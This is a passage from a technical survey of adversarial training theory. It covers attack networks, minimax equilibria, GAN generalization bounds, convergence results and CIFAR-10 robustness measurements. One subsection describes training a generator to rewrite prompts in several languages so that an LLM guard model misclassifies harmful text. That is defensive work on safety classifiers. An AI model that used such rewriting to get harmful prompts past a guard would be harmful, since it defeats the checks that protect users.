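The last row may be too pessimistic. A network with larger weights can pass from −1 to 1 over a much shorter distance, and the theorem allows the weights to grow with $n$. A better construction might therefore neglect far fewer inputs.

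The remaining conditions concern the variance of the losses. The worst attack causes at least as much loss as any other attack, so the difference between their losses is never negative. If the loss is bounded, the variance of this difference is therefore at most a constant times its mean, and the condition on the attacker's variance holds automatically. The condition on the classifier's variance need not hold, because it rules out ties. In the three-class example from the section on equilibria, a classifier can protect any one of the classes, and its robust risk is the same whichever class it protects. The losses of two such classifiers differ on individual examples but not on average, so the difference has a positive variance and a mean of zero.

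The classifier's loss must also rise no faster than quadratically as the classifier moves away from the best one, and an attack can violate this condition too. In the stability example, the worst-case logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{\varepsilon|w|})$, rises in proportion to $|w|$ near its minimum, which is faster than quadratic growth when $|w|$ is small.

The smoothness assumptions also don't cover the classifiers that the learner trains. Haldar and Song assume that attacks on smooth classifiers are piecewise smooth, but the learner trains ReLU networks, whose gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off. A larger network can have many more of these jumps.

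Finally, both players must optimise almost perfectly. For $r=10$ and a million examples, the error from imperfect optimisation must be well below 0.1. The attacker must achieve this against every classifier network the learner could choose, which gradient training does not guarantee for networks with 100,000 weights.

### From the theorem to alternating training

No one can train a separate attack network for every possible classifier, so Haldar and Song propose alternately training one attack network and one classifier against each other. They call the two schemes equivalent, based on the classical result that the solution of a zero-sum game is a Nash equilibrium. But that result is about mixed strategies, and a game between single networks can have a duality gap.

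Metzger proved that the equivalence holds in one direction. Let $L_n(f,\lambda)$ be the training loss, and suppose that neither player can improve on the pair $(\hat f,\hat\lambda)$ by more than small amounts $a$ (the learner) and $b$ (the attacker). Write $\lambda_f$ for an attack within $b$ of the best against $f$. Then

$$L_n(\hat f,\hat\lambda)\le\min_f L_n(f,\hat\lambda)+a\le\min_f L_n(f,\lambda_f)+a+b.$$

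The classifier in a near-equilibrium is therefore nearly optimal against a re-optimised attacker, and the rate theorem applies to it. The converse fails in the two-classifier game from the opening section, where both classifiers solve the min-max problem but alternating training cycles between them.

In their experiments, Haldar and Song gave each network one gradient step per round, with a learning rate five times higher for the classifier. They first used four synthetic datasets with only two features, so the results don't test the dimension dependence of the theorem. The loss of the trained classifier under attack approached that of a classifier trained against projected gradient descent. The misclassification rates were mixed:

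- On two of the datasets, the new classifier resisted all the attacks better than the standard one, but the attack network was weaker than projected gradient descent.
- On another, the attack network was about as strong as projected gradient descent, and the new classifier was slightly weaker.
- On the last one, the new classifier was better against the one-step attack and slightly worse against projected gradient descent.

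The loss figures favour the attack network, because this version of projected gradient descent stopped once it had caused an error, even if it could have raised the loss further. On two small regression datasets, where no such stopping rule applies, the attack network was stronger than projected gradient descent at larger radii. In two dimensions, searching a fine grid would have come close to an exact attacker and measured the attack gap directly, which a comparison with another imperfect attacker can't do.

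### Generators trained against a frozen classifier

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, train a generator against a single classifier that no longer changes, which removes the problem of a moving opponent. They also give a short bound on the attack gap. It assumes that the gradient of the loss changes at rate at most $L$ with the perturbation, and that some generator comes within η of the worst perturbation on every input. It also assumes that a generator whose objective has a small gradient is close to the best one, which is called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If training stops with a gradient of length $g$, the expected gap is at most

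$$\frac{L\eta^2}{2}+\frac{g^2}{2\mu},$$

where μ measures how strongly the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds. The bound contains no sample size, because it treats the generator's expected loss over the whole distribution as known.

The main difference from Haldar and Song is that Baronov and colleagues assume uniform approximation. Haldar and Song prove their version, but they have to exclude inputs near a jump in the worst perturbation. Baronov and colleagues justify their assumption with the universal approximation theorems for neural networks, which apply to continuous functions. If the worst perturbation jumps from −1 to 1, every continuous generator is off by about 1 or more on some inputs near the jump. The assumption therefore fails whenever the worst perturbation has a jump where data can occur.

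The proof of the η² term also uses an inequality in the wrong direction. It shows that the generator's loss can't be much higher than the worst-case loss, but the bound requires that it not be much lower. If the loss rises with slope 1 up to the edge of the perturbation set, then $L=0$ and the term is 0, but a generator that stops 0.1 short of the edge reaches a loss 0.1 below the worst case. Haldar and Song's conditions have the same problem at the edge. A correct bound needs an additional term proportional to η.

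The experiments attacked classifiers with no defence, using time series such as records of household power use. The table shows the share of test predictions that each attack changed, for four of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier. Each generator figure is the best result across several architectures and both single-step and iterated versions, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

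| Dataset and classifier | One gradient step | Ten gradient steps | Best generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint, convolutional | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% |
| PowerCons, convolutional | 38.2% | 88.7% | 74.4% |
| PowerCons, recurrent | 36.1% | 11.3% | 67.4% |
| Strawberry, convolutional | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% |

The best generator beat both gradient attacks in three of the nine combinations. Generators therefore produce strong attacks quickly, but even an ordinary gradient search often finds stronger ones.

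### What training against a known attack guarantees

If the attack is a fixed function that doesn't depend on the classifier, the altered examples are independent draws from a new distribution. Every ordinary learning bound then applies, with no extra term for the attack. A generator trained on separate data and then frozen is such a function. If the generator was trained on the classifier's training examples, its outputs depend on that sample, and the altered examples are no longer independent.

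The guarantee covers only this attack. More data doesn't shrink the attack gap, so a stronger attacker may still do far more damage.

A one-step attack against the current classifier is also known in advance, but as a rule rather than a fixed function. Its perturbations change with the classifier's weights, so analyzing it requires a bound like Gao and Wang's, which leaves out the attack gap.

Smoothness can limit that gap. Suppose the gradient of the loss has length $g$ at the original input and changes at rate at most $H$ within the perturbation set. A step of Euclidean length ε along the gradient raises the loss by at least $\varepsilon g-H\varepsilon^2/2$, and no attack within the same radius can raise it by more than $\varepsilon g+H\varepsilon^2/2$. The one-step attack therefore falls short of the best attack by at most $H\varepsilon^2$. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.01 if $H=1$, but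 1 if $H=100$. The loss gradient of a ReLU network can jump, in which case no finite $H$ exists.

Training against one-step attacks doesn't keep $H$ small. When each feature can change by at most ε, the attack shifts it by exactly ε, or not at all if its gradient is zero, so training never includes partial shifts. For example, if the only input is 0 on a line and ε is 1, a classifier could be right at −1, 0 and 1 but wrong at 1/2. Its error under the one-step attack would be 0 for any number of training examples, but its robust risk would be 1.

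The GunPoint result shows that the gap can be nearly as large in practice. An evaluator who used only the one-step attack would report that 6.4% of predictions can change, when ten smaller steps change 98.9%. On the recurrent PowerCons classifier, however, the multi-step attack changed fewer predictions than the one-step attack, and a generator changed more than either. An evaluator can run all the attacks on each input and count it as vulnerable if any succeeds, but the result is still a lower bound on the share of inputs whose predictions an exact attacker could change.

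## Equilibrium and convergence when both players are networks

Haldar and Song's rate for an attack network assumes that both players optimise almost perfectly. But two players who take turns optimising perfectly may never converge, and a single pair of networks may have no equilibrium. In this section, ε is the attacker's radius, τ is the error the players tolerate, and $p$ is the number of weights in a network.

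### Alternating training that cycles

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved that alternating training can fail even when the classifier is linear and the attacker finds the worst attack exactly. In their game, feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$ for inputs with label $y$, and the features are independent given the label. The attacker can change each feature by up to ε. In each round the attacker finds the worst attack on the current weights $w$, and the learner then fully minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty of $\tfrac\lambda2\|w\|_2^2$ on the attacked data.

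Weak features, those with $|\mu_i|\le\varepsilon$, cause the trouble because the attacker can push their means past zero. For example, suppose the only feature equals 0.1 for positive inputs and −0.1 for negative ones, with ε = 0.3 and λ = 0.2. If the weight is positive, the attacker moves positive inputs to −0.2 and negative ones to 0.2. The feature now has the wrong sign, so the learner refits with a weight of −1. The attacker then reverses direction and moves positive inputs to 0.4, and the learner refits with a weight of 2. These two rounds repeat forever.

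| Learner's weight | Positive inputs after the attack it was fitted to | Training loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The losses include the penalty. The last row shows the equilibrium, which the alternation does not reach. At equilibrium, the attacker moves every input to exactly 0, using only a third of its allowance. The feature then carries no information about the label, so the learner's best weight is 0. All attacks do equally well against that weight, so the attacker has no reason to change either. If the attacker used its full allowance, the feature would become informative again and the learner would move its weight away from 0.

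In general, the equilibrium attack shifts strong features by the full ε and each weak feature by its own mean. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives every weak feature zero weight. The classifier is unique because, in a zero-sum game, the classifier from one equilibrium is also a best reply to the attack from any other, and the penalty ensures that each attack has only one best reply.

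The non-convergence theorem assumes one strong feature, many weak ones that each have a mean below ε/2, and a large enough penalty. Under these conditions, the learner keeps relying on the weak features, whose weights change sign every round. A simulation used ε = 0.02, a strong feature that matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak features with mean and standard deviation 0.01. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. Substituting the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimising that loss directly gave 70% on both, the most that the strong feature allows.

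The cycle depends on the learner refitting completely between attacks. The gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient at the worst input, a fact the stability analysis also used. A learner that takes only one gradient step per attack therefore descends the worst-case loss, which is convex here. In the one-feature example, steps of size 0.01 bring the weight to within 0.004 of zero and keep it there.

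Balcan and colleagues observed the difference when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With one gradient step per attack, alternating training was about as robust as direct minimisation. Using two steps lowered its accuracy under attack by 10 points, and using three lowered it by almost 20 in total. They called this surprising, but with a single step the two methods follow the same gradient. Standard adversarial training also computes a new attack for each classifier update, so the theorem doesn't show that it cycles. An attack network that learns by small steps is different, because its attack may lag behind the current classifier.

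### What two samples reveal about two distributions

Much of the theory of games between two networks comes from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs). A generator turns random noise into artificial examples, such as images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminator $D$ outputs a number between 0 and 1. In a simple version of the game, its payoff is its average output on real examples minus its average output on generated ones. The generator is trained to make that difference small.

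Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what a generator's success on a finite sample implies about the true distributions. Earlier accounts assumed a discriminator of unlimited capacity. If the discriminator can be any function with slope at most 1, the best payoff is the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ from the section on equilibria. If it can be any function and the payoff uses logarithms, the result is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which reaches its maximum of $\log 2$ when the two distributions don't overlap.

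In high dimension, the value of either quantity on samples can be far from its value on the distributions. Suppose the real and generated distributions are the same Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, scaled so that a typical point has length 1. Two independent points are usually about 1.4 apart, and the probability that they are less than 1 apart is below $10^{-41}$. A million points from each distribution give $10^{12}$ pairs, so almost certainly no pair is that close, and the Wasserstein distance between the samples is at least 1, although the true distance is 0. The samples also share no points, so their Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ instead of 0. Sample points being this far apart is also why the attack game's value on samples was 0 instead of 1/2 when the learner could use any function.

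A discriminator with $p$ weights can exploit far less of this accidental structure. Arora and colleagues define the neural net distance as the best payoff within such a class. They proved that its sample value is within τ of its true value, with high probability, once each sample contains on the order of

$$\frac{p\log(p/\tau)}{\tau^2}$$

examples, where the logarithm also contains the rate at which the discriminator's output changes with its weights. The proof uses a grid of weights, like the bounds for deep networks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, 10,000 weights and τ = 0.1 require a million examples. *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (2018) later proved that computing the distance directly from the samples is an optimal way to estimate it, as far as the sample size and the norms of the weight matrices are concerned.

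The bound that makes a small sample sufficient also applies to the distance between the real distribution and a sample from it. So a generator that has memorised a million real images and returns one at random would fool every discriminator in this example to within 0.1. Giving the discriminator more real images wouldn't help, because it is limited by its capacity.

### Mixtures of finitely many networks

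The GAN game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, but these may spread probability over infinitely many networks. Arora and colleagues showed that a finite mixture of generators is nearly as good, assuming that for every point, some generator produces outputs arbitrarily close to it.

This assumption determines the value of the game. The generator player can approximate the real distribution as closely as desired by mixing generators that each target one real example, so the discriminator can't do better than always answering 1/2. The remaining step is to replace this infinite mixture with a finite one.

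The proof draws $T$ generators independently from an optimal mixture and gives them equal weight. For any fixed discriminator, their average payoff is a mean of $T$ independent bounded numbers, so the probability that it exceeds its expected value by more than $\tau/2$ falls exponentially in $\tau^2T$. The draw must work against every discriminator at once, so the proof again covers the discriminators with a grid. The logarithm of the number of grid points is of order $p\log(p/\tau)$. When $T$ is of order $p\log(p/\tau)/\tau^2$, the probability that the draw fails at some grid point is below 1, so at least one choice of $T$ generators succeeds against the whole grid. This extends to all discriminators because the payoff changes at a limited rate with the discriminator's weights.

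With $p$ = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, that is about a million generators, ignoring constants and logarithms. In practice, Arora and colleagues trained at most five at a time. They also showed how to combine a mixture into a single generator. This larger network passes its noise through every component and uses one extra random number to choose which output to keep. It switches off the other components by adding a large negative number before their last ReLU. The network has about $p^2/\tau^2$ weights, or 10 billion in this example.

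### From generators to attackers

The sampling argument also applies to mixtures of classifiers. Suppose that the attacks come from networks with $p_\lambda$ weights and that the loss is bounded and Lipschitz in those weights. Then drawing about $p_\lambda/\tau^2$ classifiers, up to logarithmic factors, from a near-optimal mixture gives an equal-weight mixture whose average loss is within $\tau$ of the original's against every such attack. The compactness proof in the section on equilibria showed that finite mixtures suffice but gave no useful bound on their size. The sampling bound holds only for learned attackers, so the attack gap remains.

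The sample size differs slightly from the GAN case. In a GAN, the real examples enter only the discriminator's part of the payoff, so the grid doesn't need to cover the generators. An attack network alters the training examples, so the loss on each one depends on both networks and the grid has to cover both. The sample size is then of order $(p_f+p_\lambda)/\tau^2$, again up to logarithms, where $p_f$ is the number of weights in the classifier. If each network has 10,000 weights and τ = 0.1, that is on the order of 2 million examples.

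The GAN argument for the value doesn't apply to the attack game. In a GAN, a successful generator reduces every discriminator to guessing, so the discriminator's equilibrium strategy is a constant and requires no training. In the attack game, the value depends on how far the attacker can make the classes overlap, and a constant classifier is usually a bad strategy, so the learner has to find a better one.

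In *Adversarial Example Games*, Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved a minimax theorem for the attack game. Their attacker must fool a classifier that it can't see or query, and knows only which class of models the classifier belongs to. It trains a generator $g(x,y,z)$, where $z$ is random noise, against a representative classifier from that class. An equilibrium generator guarantees at least the value of the game against every classifier in the class.

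The theorem requires a convex loss and a convex class of classifiers, and the generator may be any measurable function. The proof replaces each generator with the distribution of altered examples it produces and applies Fan's minimax theorem, as Meunier and colleagues did. The class of all measurable functions is convex, and so is the class of all linear classifiers on fixed features. Networks of a fixed size don't form a convex class, because the average of two such networks usually needs a larger network. Bose and colleagues leave both the minimax theorem and the convergence of gradient training open for networks.

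For logistic regression with an attack of up to ε on each feature, they also give an explicit equilibrium. If the best robust weights $w^*$ have no zero entry, the attack that shifts every feature by ε against the sign of its weight in $w^*$ forms an equilibrium with $w^*$. Near $w^*$ the signs don't change, so the loss under this fixed attack equals the worst-case loss. Therefore $w^*$ is a local minimum of the loss under the fixed attack, and because that loss is convex, it is also a global minimum.

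The condition excludes the kind of case that caused alternating training to cycle. In the one-feature example, the best weight for the logistic loss is also 0, and the sign of the weight doesn't determine the attack. The attacker has to choose the shift that removes all the information from the feature.

### One pair of networks

Even if networks of a fixed size don't form a convex class, a larger network may be able to represent the average of several smaller ones. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2020) used this idea in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* to prove an approximate minimax theorem for a single pair of networks. The payoff may depend on the weights in a complicated way, but it must be linear in each player's model, meaning the function or distribution the network represents. The proof has three steps.

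1. Allow each player to use averages of functions or mixtures of distributions from its class. The sets of allowed models are then convex, and Sion's minimax theorem gives the game a value.
2. Approximate the equilibrium with finite averages. By the same sampling argument as before, about $q/\tau^2$ networks with $q$ weights each are enough, up to logarithms.
3. Fit each average into one network. For functions, place the small networks side by side and average their outputs. For distributions, divide the noise interval from 0 to 1 into equal parts and let each part drive one of the small networks.

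The large networks have about $p=q^2/\tau^2$ weights. Turning this around, a pair of networks with $p$ weights is in approximate equilibrium against opponents with about

$$q=\tau\sqrt p$$

weights, leaving out constants and logarithms. For a network with 100 million weights and τ = 0.1, that means opponents with about 1,000 weights. The theorem doesn't rule out that an opponent of equal size could do much better. A gradient attack computes with all of the classifier's own weights, so a guarantee against such small networks generally doesn't cover it.

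The match with adversarial training is also imperfect. The payoff is linear in the altered distribution, but it is linear in the classifier only for particular losses, such as the probability that a randomised classifier errs, and not for cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The third step assumes that the network producing a distribution has a single random number as its only input, whereas an attack network also receives the original image. Gidel and colleagues expect that extending the result to higher-dimensional inputs is possible but very challenging. The network that Arora and colleagues built for GANs allows more noise inputs, but it needs a special selector instead of a standard architecture.

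Gidel and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training may need a different solution, in which one player commits first. That player is the developer, so the goal is the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss, whether or not it belongs to an equilibrium. An equilibrium mainly helps with training, because it gives two networks that learn from each other a point where both can stop changing.

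### A convergence guarantee and its width

Even if an equilibrium exists, gradient training need not find it. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, proved that it does for a class of games between two-layer networks. They measure progress by the Nash gap of a pair of networks, which adds up how much each player could gain by switching to its best reply:

$$\max_{\phi'}L(F_\theta,G_{\phi'})-\min_{\theta'}L(F_{\theta'},G_\phi).$$

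Here $F_\theta$ is the minimising network and $G_\phi$ is the maximising one. In the one-feature game, the weight 2 and the attack it was fitted to have a Nash gap of 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, but a training log would record only the loss, 0.6. The gap is 0 at the equilibrium. The Nash gap of any pair is at least the duality gap of the game, so training can bring the Nash gap to zero only if the duality gap is zero.

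The theorem requires a hidden convex-concave structure, meaning the game is convex-concave in the networks' outputs but not in their weights. Specifically, the loss is a strongly convex function of the first network's outputs, minus a strongly convex function of the second's, plus a term that is linear in each. The networks have smooth activations, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth approximations to it. Training starts from random Gaussian weights, and the players take gradient steps in turn. Simultaneous steps can diverge even in games with this structure.

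Hidden convexity helps only if small changes in the weights can move the outputs in every direction. Otherwise a player may be unable to make an improvement that it could make by choosing its outputs directly. Wide random networks start with this flexibility with high probability, but the main difficulty is showing that they keep it during training. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis bound the total distance the weights travel, so that training ends before the networks leave the region where the outputs remain flexible. Within that region, a two-sided version of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds, and the number of steps grows only with $\log(1/\tau)$.

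The cost is in the width. For $n$ training points with $d$ features, each network needs on the order of

$$\mu^2\,\frac{n^3}{d}$$

hidden units, up to logarithms, where μ measures the strong convexity. Each hidden unit has $d$ incoming weights, so the first layer has about $\mu^2n^3$ weights whatever the input dimension. The table takes μ = 1 and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Training points | Hidden units for $d=3{,}072$ | Weights in the first layer |
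|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330,000 | 1 billion |
| 50,000 | 41 billion | 125 trillion |

According to Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, comparable results for ordinary training, with one network and no opponent, need a width that grows only linearly in $n$. Their own result has cubic growth because the proof needs stronger control over the path of two interacting players, but cubic growth may not be necessary.

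The theorem concerns the game on the training points, so it bounds the optimization error but not the robust generalization gap. Combining it with a bound based on the number of weights $p$ doesn't work. With 1,000 training points, each network has at least a billion weights, so a sample size of order $p/\tau^2$ would mean about 100 billion samples at $\tau = 0.1$. More data makes the mismatch worse, because the required width grows with the cube of the sample size. A guarantee for new data would have to use something other than the number of weights, such as how little the weights move, as Li and Telgarsky did.

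Standard adversarial training also doesn't have the form the theorem requires. The theorem's loss combines the two networks' outputs at fixed data points. When an attack network alters an image, the classifier's input depends on the attacker's output, and the loss generally isn't concave in the perturbation.

A second result in the paper is closer to the setting of an adversarial attack, because the two players choose the inputs to fixed networks. The loss is convex-concave in the networks' outputs. If the networks have random weights, then with high probability alternating gradient steps reach a Nash gap of τ in about $1/\tau$ steps, up to logarithmic factors. A trained classifier doesn't have random weights, so this result doesn't show that gradient attacks on it find the worst input.

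### A prompt generator against a guard model

Language models give the two players a different kind of move. A guard model is a classifier that labels the text going into or out of a chatbot as safe or harmful. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained one against a generator that rewrites labelled prompts in English, French, German or Spanish so that the guard misclassifies them. The rewritten prompt $\tilde x$ should keep the original label $y$. In theory, the players solve

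$$\min_{p_\theta}\max_{p_\phi}\ \mathbb E_{\tilde x\sim p_\phi}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\phi\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the guard and $p_\phi$ the generator. The last term penalises the generator for departing from the language model it started as. A larger β keeps it closer.

Deng and colleagues proved that this game has an equilibrium and that alternating best replies converge to it if β is large enough. Both results concern probability distributions over a finite set of prompts. The loss is convex in the guard's probabilities and concave in the generator's, so the minimax theorem applies. The loss isn't convex or concave in the weights of two language models, and the theorem doesn't show that training those weights reaches the equilibrium.

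The convergence proof uses explicit formulas for both players' best replies. The generator multiplies the reference probability of each prompt by $e^{\text{loss}/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. For each prompt, the guard outputs how often that prompt occurs with each label. If the two replies together shrink the distance between any two strategies by at least a fixed factor, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees convergence to a single point. This condition is easier to satisfy when β is large, because the generator then hardly reacts to the guard.

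How large β must be follows from the published constants. The proof needs

$$\frac{4}{\alpha\,\beta\,\delta\,\gamma^{1+1/\beta}}<1.$$

The guard must give each label a probability of at least γ, so γ is at most 1/2. Every prompt must have an overall probability of at least α, so α is at most $1/N$ if there are $N$ possible prompts. δ is a lower bound on the generator's rescaling constant, and δ can't exceed $(1-\gamma)^{-1/\beta}$ because the guard may give the right label a probability of $1-\gamma$ on every prompt. Together these limits make the left side at least $8N/\beta$, so β must be more than eight times the number of possible prompts.

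With only ten possible prompts, the condition requires β to exceed 80. Raising a prompt's loss by 1 then makes the generator at most 1.3% more likely to choose it. The actual training used β = 0.01, where the same formula gives a factor of about $10^{43}$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so training might still converge with this β, though the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

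The practical algorithm also differs from alternating best replies. In each round, the guard trains from scratch on the original data plus all the generated prompts that earlier guards misclassified. Keeping old attacks may reduce the cycling that occurs when a learner refits only to the latest attack. The generator learns from pairs of rewritten prompts to favor the one that fooled the guard. A language model scores how harmful each rewritten prompt is, and the algorithm discards prompts whose score doesn't match the original label. This filter replaces the perturbation set, and its mistakes can put wrong labels in the training data.

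The resulting guard, with 0.5 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 74.9 on six English test sets. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) Meta's Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 63.4 but did better on two of the six sets. All six sets consist of fixed prompts, so the scores measure ordinary accuracy on those prompts. To estimate how far the finished guard is from an equilibrium, an evaluator would have to train a new generator against it and count how many more prompts get through.

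## CIFAR-10: the bounds against measured robustness

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the usual attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. For one standard network in this setting, a norm-based bound is about 100 billion times the measured robust generalization gap. More data makes networks more robust, but the measured error falls much more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

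### Near-perfect training, poor test results

For their 2026 article, Xiao and colleagues trained 88 networks of the VGG type, which are plain stacks of 11 to 19 layers. Training lasted 200 passes over the data, with a step size of 0.1 for the first 100 passes, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. In adversarial training, the attacker took 20 steps of projected gradient descent on each image, and at test time it took 40. Each attack step changed a pixel by up to 2/255. The 19-layer network gave these results on CIFAR-10:

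| Training | Error measured | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Without an attack | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 points |
| Ordinary | Under attack | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | Without an attack | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 points |
| Adversarial | Under attack | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 points |

Under attack, the adversarially trained network classifies almost every training image correctly but misclassifies more than half of the test images. Its optimization error against this attacker is close to zero, so nearly all of its measured robust error is generalization gap. The ordinary network has no robust generalization gap, but only because the attacker fools it on every image.

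### Weight norms and a bound of 60 billion

The norm-based bounds contain the product of the layers' norms divided by the margin. Xiao and colleagues defined an image's margin as the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and used the 5th percentile over the training images. For adversarially trained networks, they computed the margins on attacked images. Dividing by the margin is necessary because doubling the last layer's weights doubles both the product and the margin without changing any prediction.

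On CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, this ratio was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. Most of the difference came from the norms, although the margins were also smaller. The resulting bounds on CIFAR-10 exceed $10^9$. In their 2023 paper, Xiao and colleagues evaluated the PAC-Bayesian bounds for separately trained 19-layer VGG networks:

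| Dataset and training | Measured gap | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.13% | $1.33\times10^4$ |
| MNIST, adversarial | 9.67% | $3.23\times10^4$ |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 9.21% | $1.34\times10^9$ |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 51.41% | $5.97\times10^{10}$ |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 23.61% | $3.41\times10^{11}$ |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 78.82% | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

A gap can't exceed 1, so all six bounds are vacuous. If the norms and the margin stayed the same, the bound for adversarial training on CIFAR-10 would fall below 1 at about $2\times10^{26}$ images.

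Every possible gap satisfies a bound of 60 billion, so these measurements can neither confirm nor refute the theorem. They can still show whether the norms and the gap tend to rise together, but the theorem doesn't explain that empirical pattern. On each dataset, adversarial training raises both the bound and the gap, but by unrelated amounts. It multiplies the bound by 2.4 and the gap by 8.6 on MNIST, and the bound by 45 and the gap by 5.6 on CIFAR-10. Between datasets, a larger bound doesn't always come with a larger gap. The gap is slightly larger for adversarial training on MNIST than for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, although the bound is about 40,000 times smaller.

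The 2026 article also treats each gap as proportional to its bound, which an upper bound doesn't justify. On that basis, it attributes part of the robust gap to the attack itself and part to the larger weights. But the adversarially trained network in the first table has the same weights with or without an attack, and its gap still rises from 26 to 59 points under attack. With pixel values between 0 and 1, replacing $X$ with $X+\varepsilon$ to account for the attack raises the bound by only about 3%. The smaller margin under attack may explain some of the rest. The article's robust bound also has a factor for the network's width that the ordinary bound lacks, but that factor comes from the proof method.

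Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, gives a more direct test because it changes the norms within adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues normally used a decay of $5\times10^{-4}$, which gave the best robust accuracy. They also tried values from $10^{-3}$ to $9\times10^{-3}$. Stronger decay reduced the norms, and the gap was smallest between about $3\times10^{-3}$ and $7\times10^{-3}$.

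However, the training error also rose. From $6\times10^{-3}$ upward the margin was negative, so the network misclassified at least 5% of the attacked training images. At $9\times10^{-3}$ the training and test errors were both 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The experiment therefore supports a link between norms and the gap, but it can't separate the effect of smaller norms from the effect of a poorer fit. It also shows that the smallest gap and the best robust accuracy occur at different settings. Even the lowest weight-norm figure under adversarial training, $6.01\times10^{12}$, was three times the figure for ordinary training.

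### How much the attack misses

The VGG experiments used projected gradient descent, so the true robust error may be higher than 58.92%. We can estimate the attack gap by comparing the results with those of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that includes improved versions of projected gradient descent. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual difference at about one percentage point when projected gradient descent takes 40 steps and maximises a margin-based loss. The difference was larger in older evaluations. Carmon and colleagues reported 62.5% accuracy under their strongest attack in 2019, but the RobustBench leaderboard (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) lists their network at 59.53%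 under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues' network has a reported accuracy of 47% and a leaderboard accuracy of 44.04%, assuming that both figures describe the same network. If the VGG network's attack gap is also one to three points, its robust error is 60% to 62%, and the attack gap on this benchmark is at most about a twentieth of the generalization gap.

AutoAttack isn't an exact attacker either. For five of the leaderboard's entries from 2019 and 2020, the developers' own attack was stronger, but only by 0.01 to 0.06 points, or one to six test images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a separately designed attack, BETA, matches AutoAttack. This agreement suggests that little of the gap remains for these networks, but doesn't prove it, because all the attacks are searches and could miss the same inputs.

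The gap can be much larger for other defences. *RobustBench* reports that AutoAttack gave lower robustness than the original publications in almost all cases. Four published defences on the RobustBench leaderboard classify 89% to 94% of unaltered images correctly but have less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack. A small attack gap for networks trained against a multi-step attack is therefore weak evidence that the gap will be small for a defence that works differently.

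The attacker's radius affects measured accuracy far more than the choice among strong attacks does. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that an 18-layer network trained against ten-step attacks has 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 8/255 and 22.29% at 16/255.

### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Rice, Wong and Kolter described robust overfitting, in which test accuracy under attack falls late in training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows the effect in an 18-layer residual network trained against ten-step attacks and tested against 20-step attacks. Robust test accuracy peaks right after the learning rate is first reduced, then drops significantly.

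In the VGG experiments, the first reduction came after 100 passes, and training continued for another 100. The final error of 58.92% may therefore be well above the lowest error the network reached. Stopping training near that point is a simple remedy that requires no new data.

Robust overfitting is hard to explain with a bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the sample size, since neither changes during training. The stability bounds grow with training time but are too loose to predict when robust test accuracy peaks. A norm-based bound evaluated on the current weights can also change during training, but on CIFAR-10 it is vacuous throughout the relevant range.

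### More real images

The cleanest comparison of sample sizes comes from CIFAR-100, because Xiao and colleagues trained the same VGG designs on 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 images. The table compares the smallest and largest sizes:

| Network and measurement | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | $1/\sqrt n$ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, ordinary error | 74% | 37% | 33% |
| 19 layers, ordinary error | 68% | 38% | 30% |
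| 16 layers, robust error | 88% | 81% | 39% |
| 19 layers, robust error | 88% | 79% | 39% |

The last column divides the first error by $\sqrt5$. Ordinary error falls almost that fast, but robust error hardly falls. In the Gaussian model from the section on linear classifiers, robust risk also stays near its maximum at sample sizes where ordinary learning already succeeds. The measurements are consistent with the model but don't test it, because nobody knows whether CIFAR-10 images resemble it.

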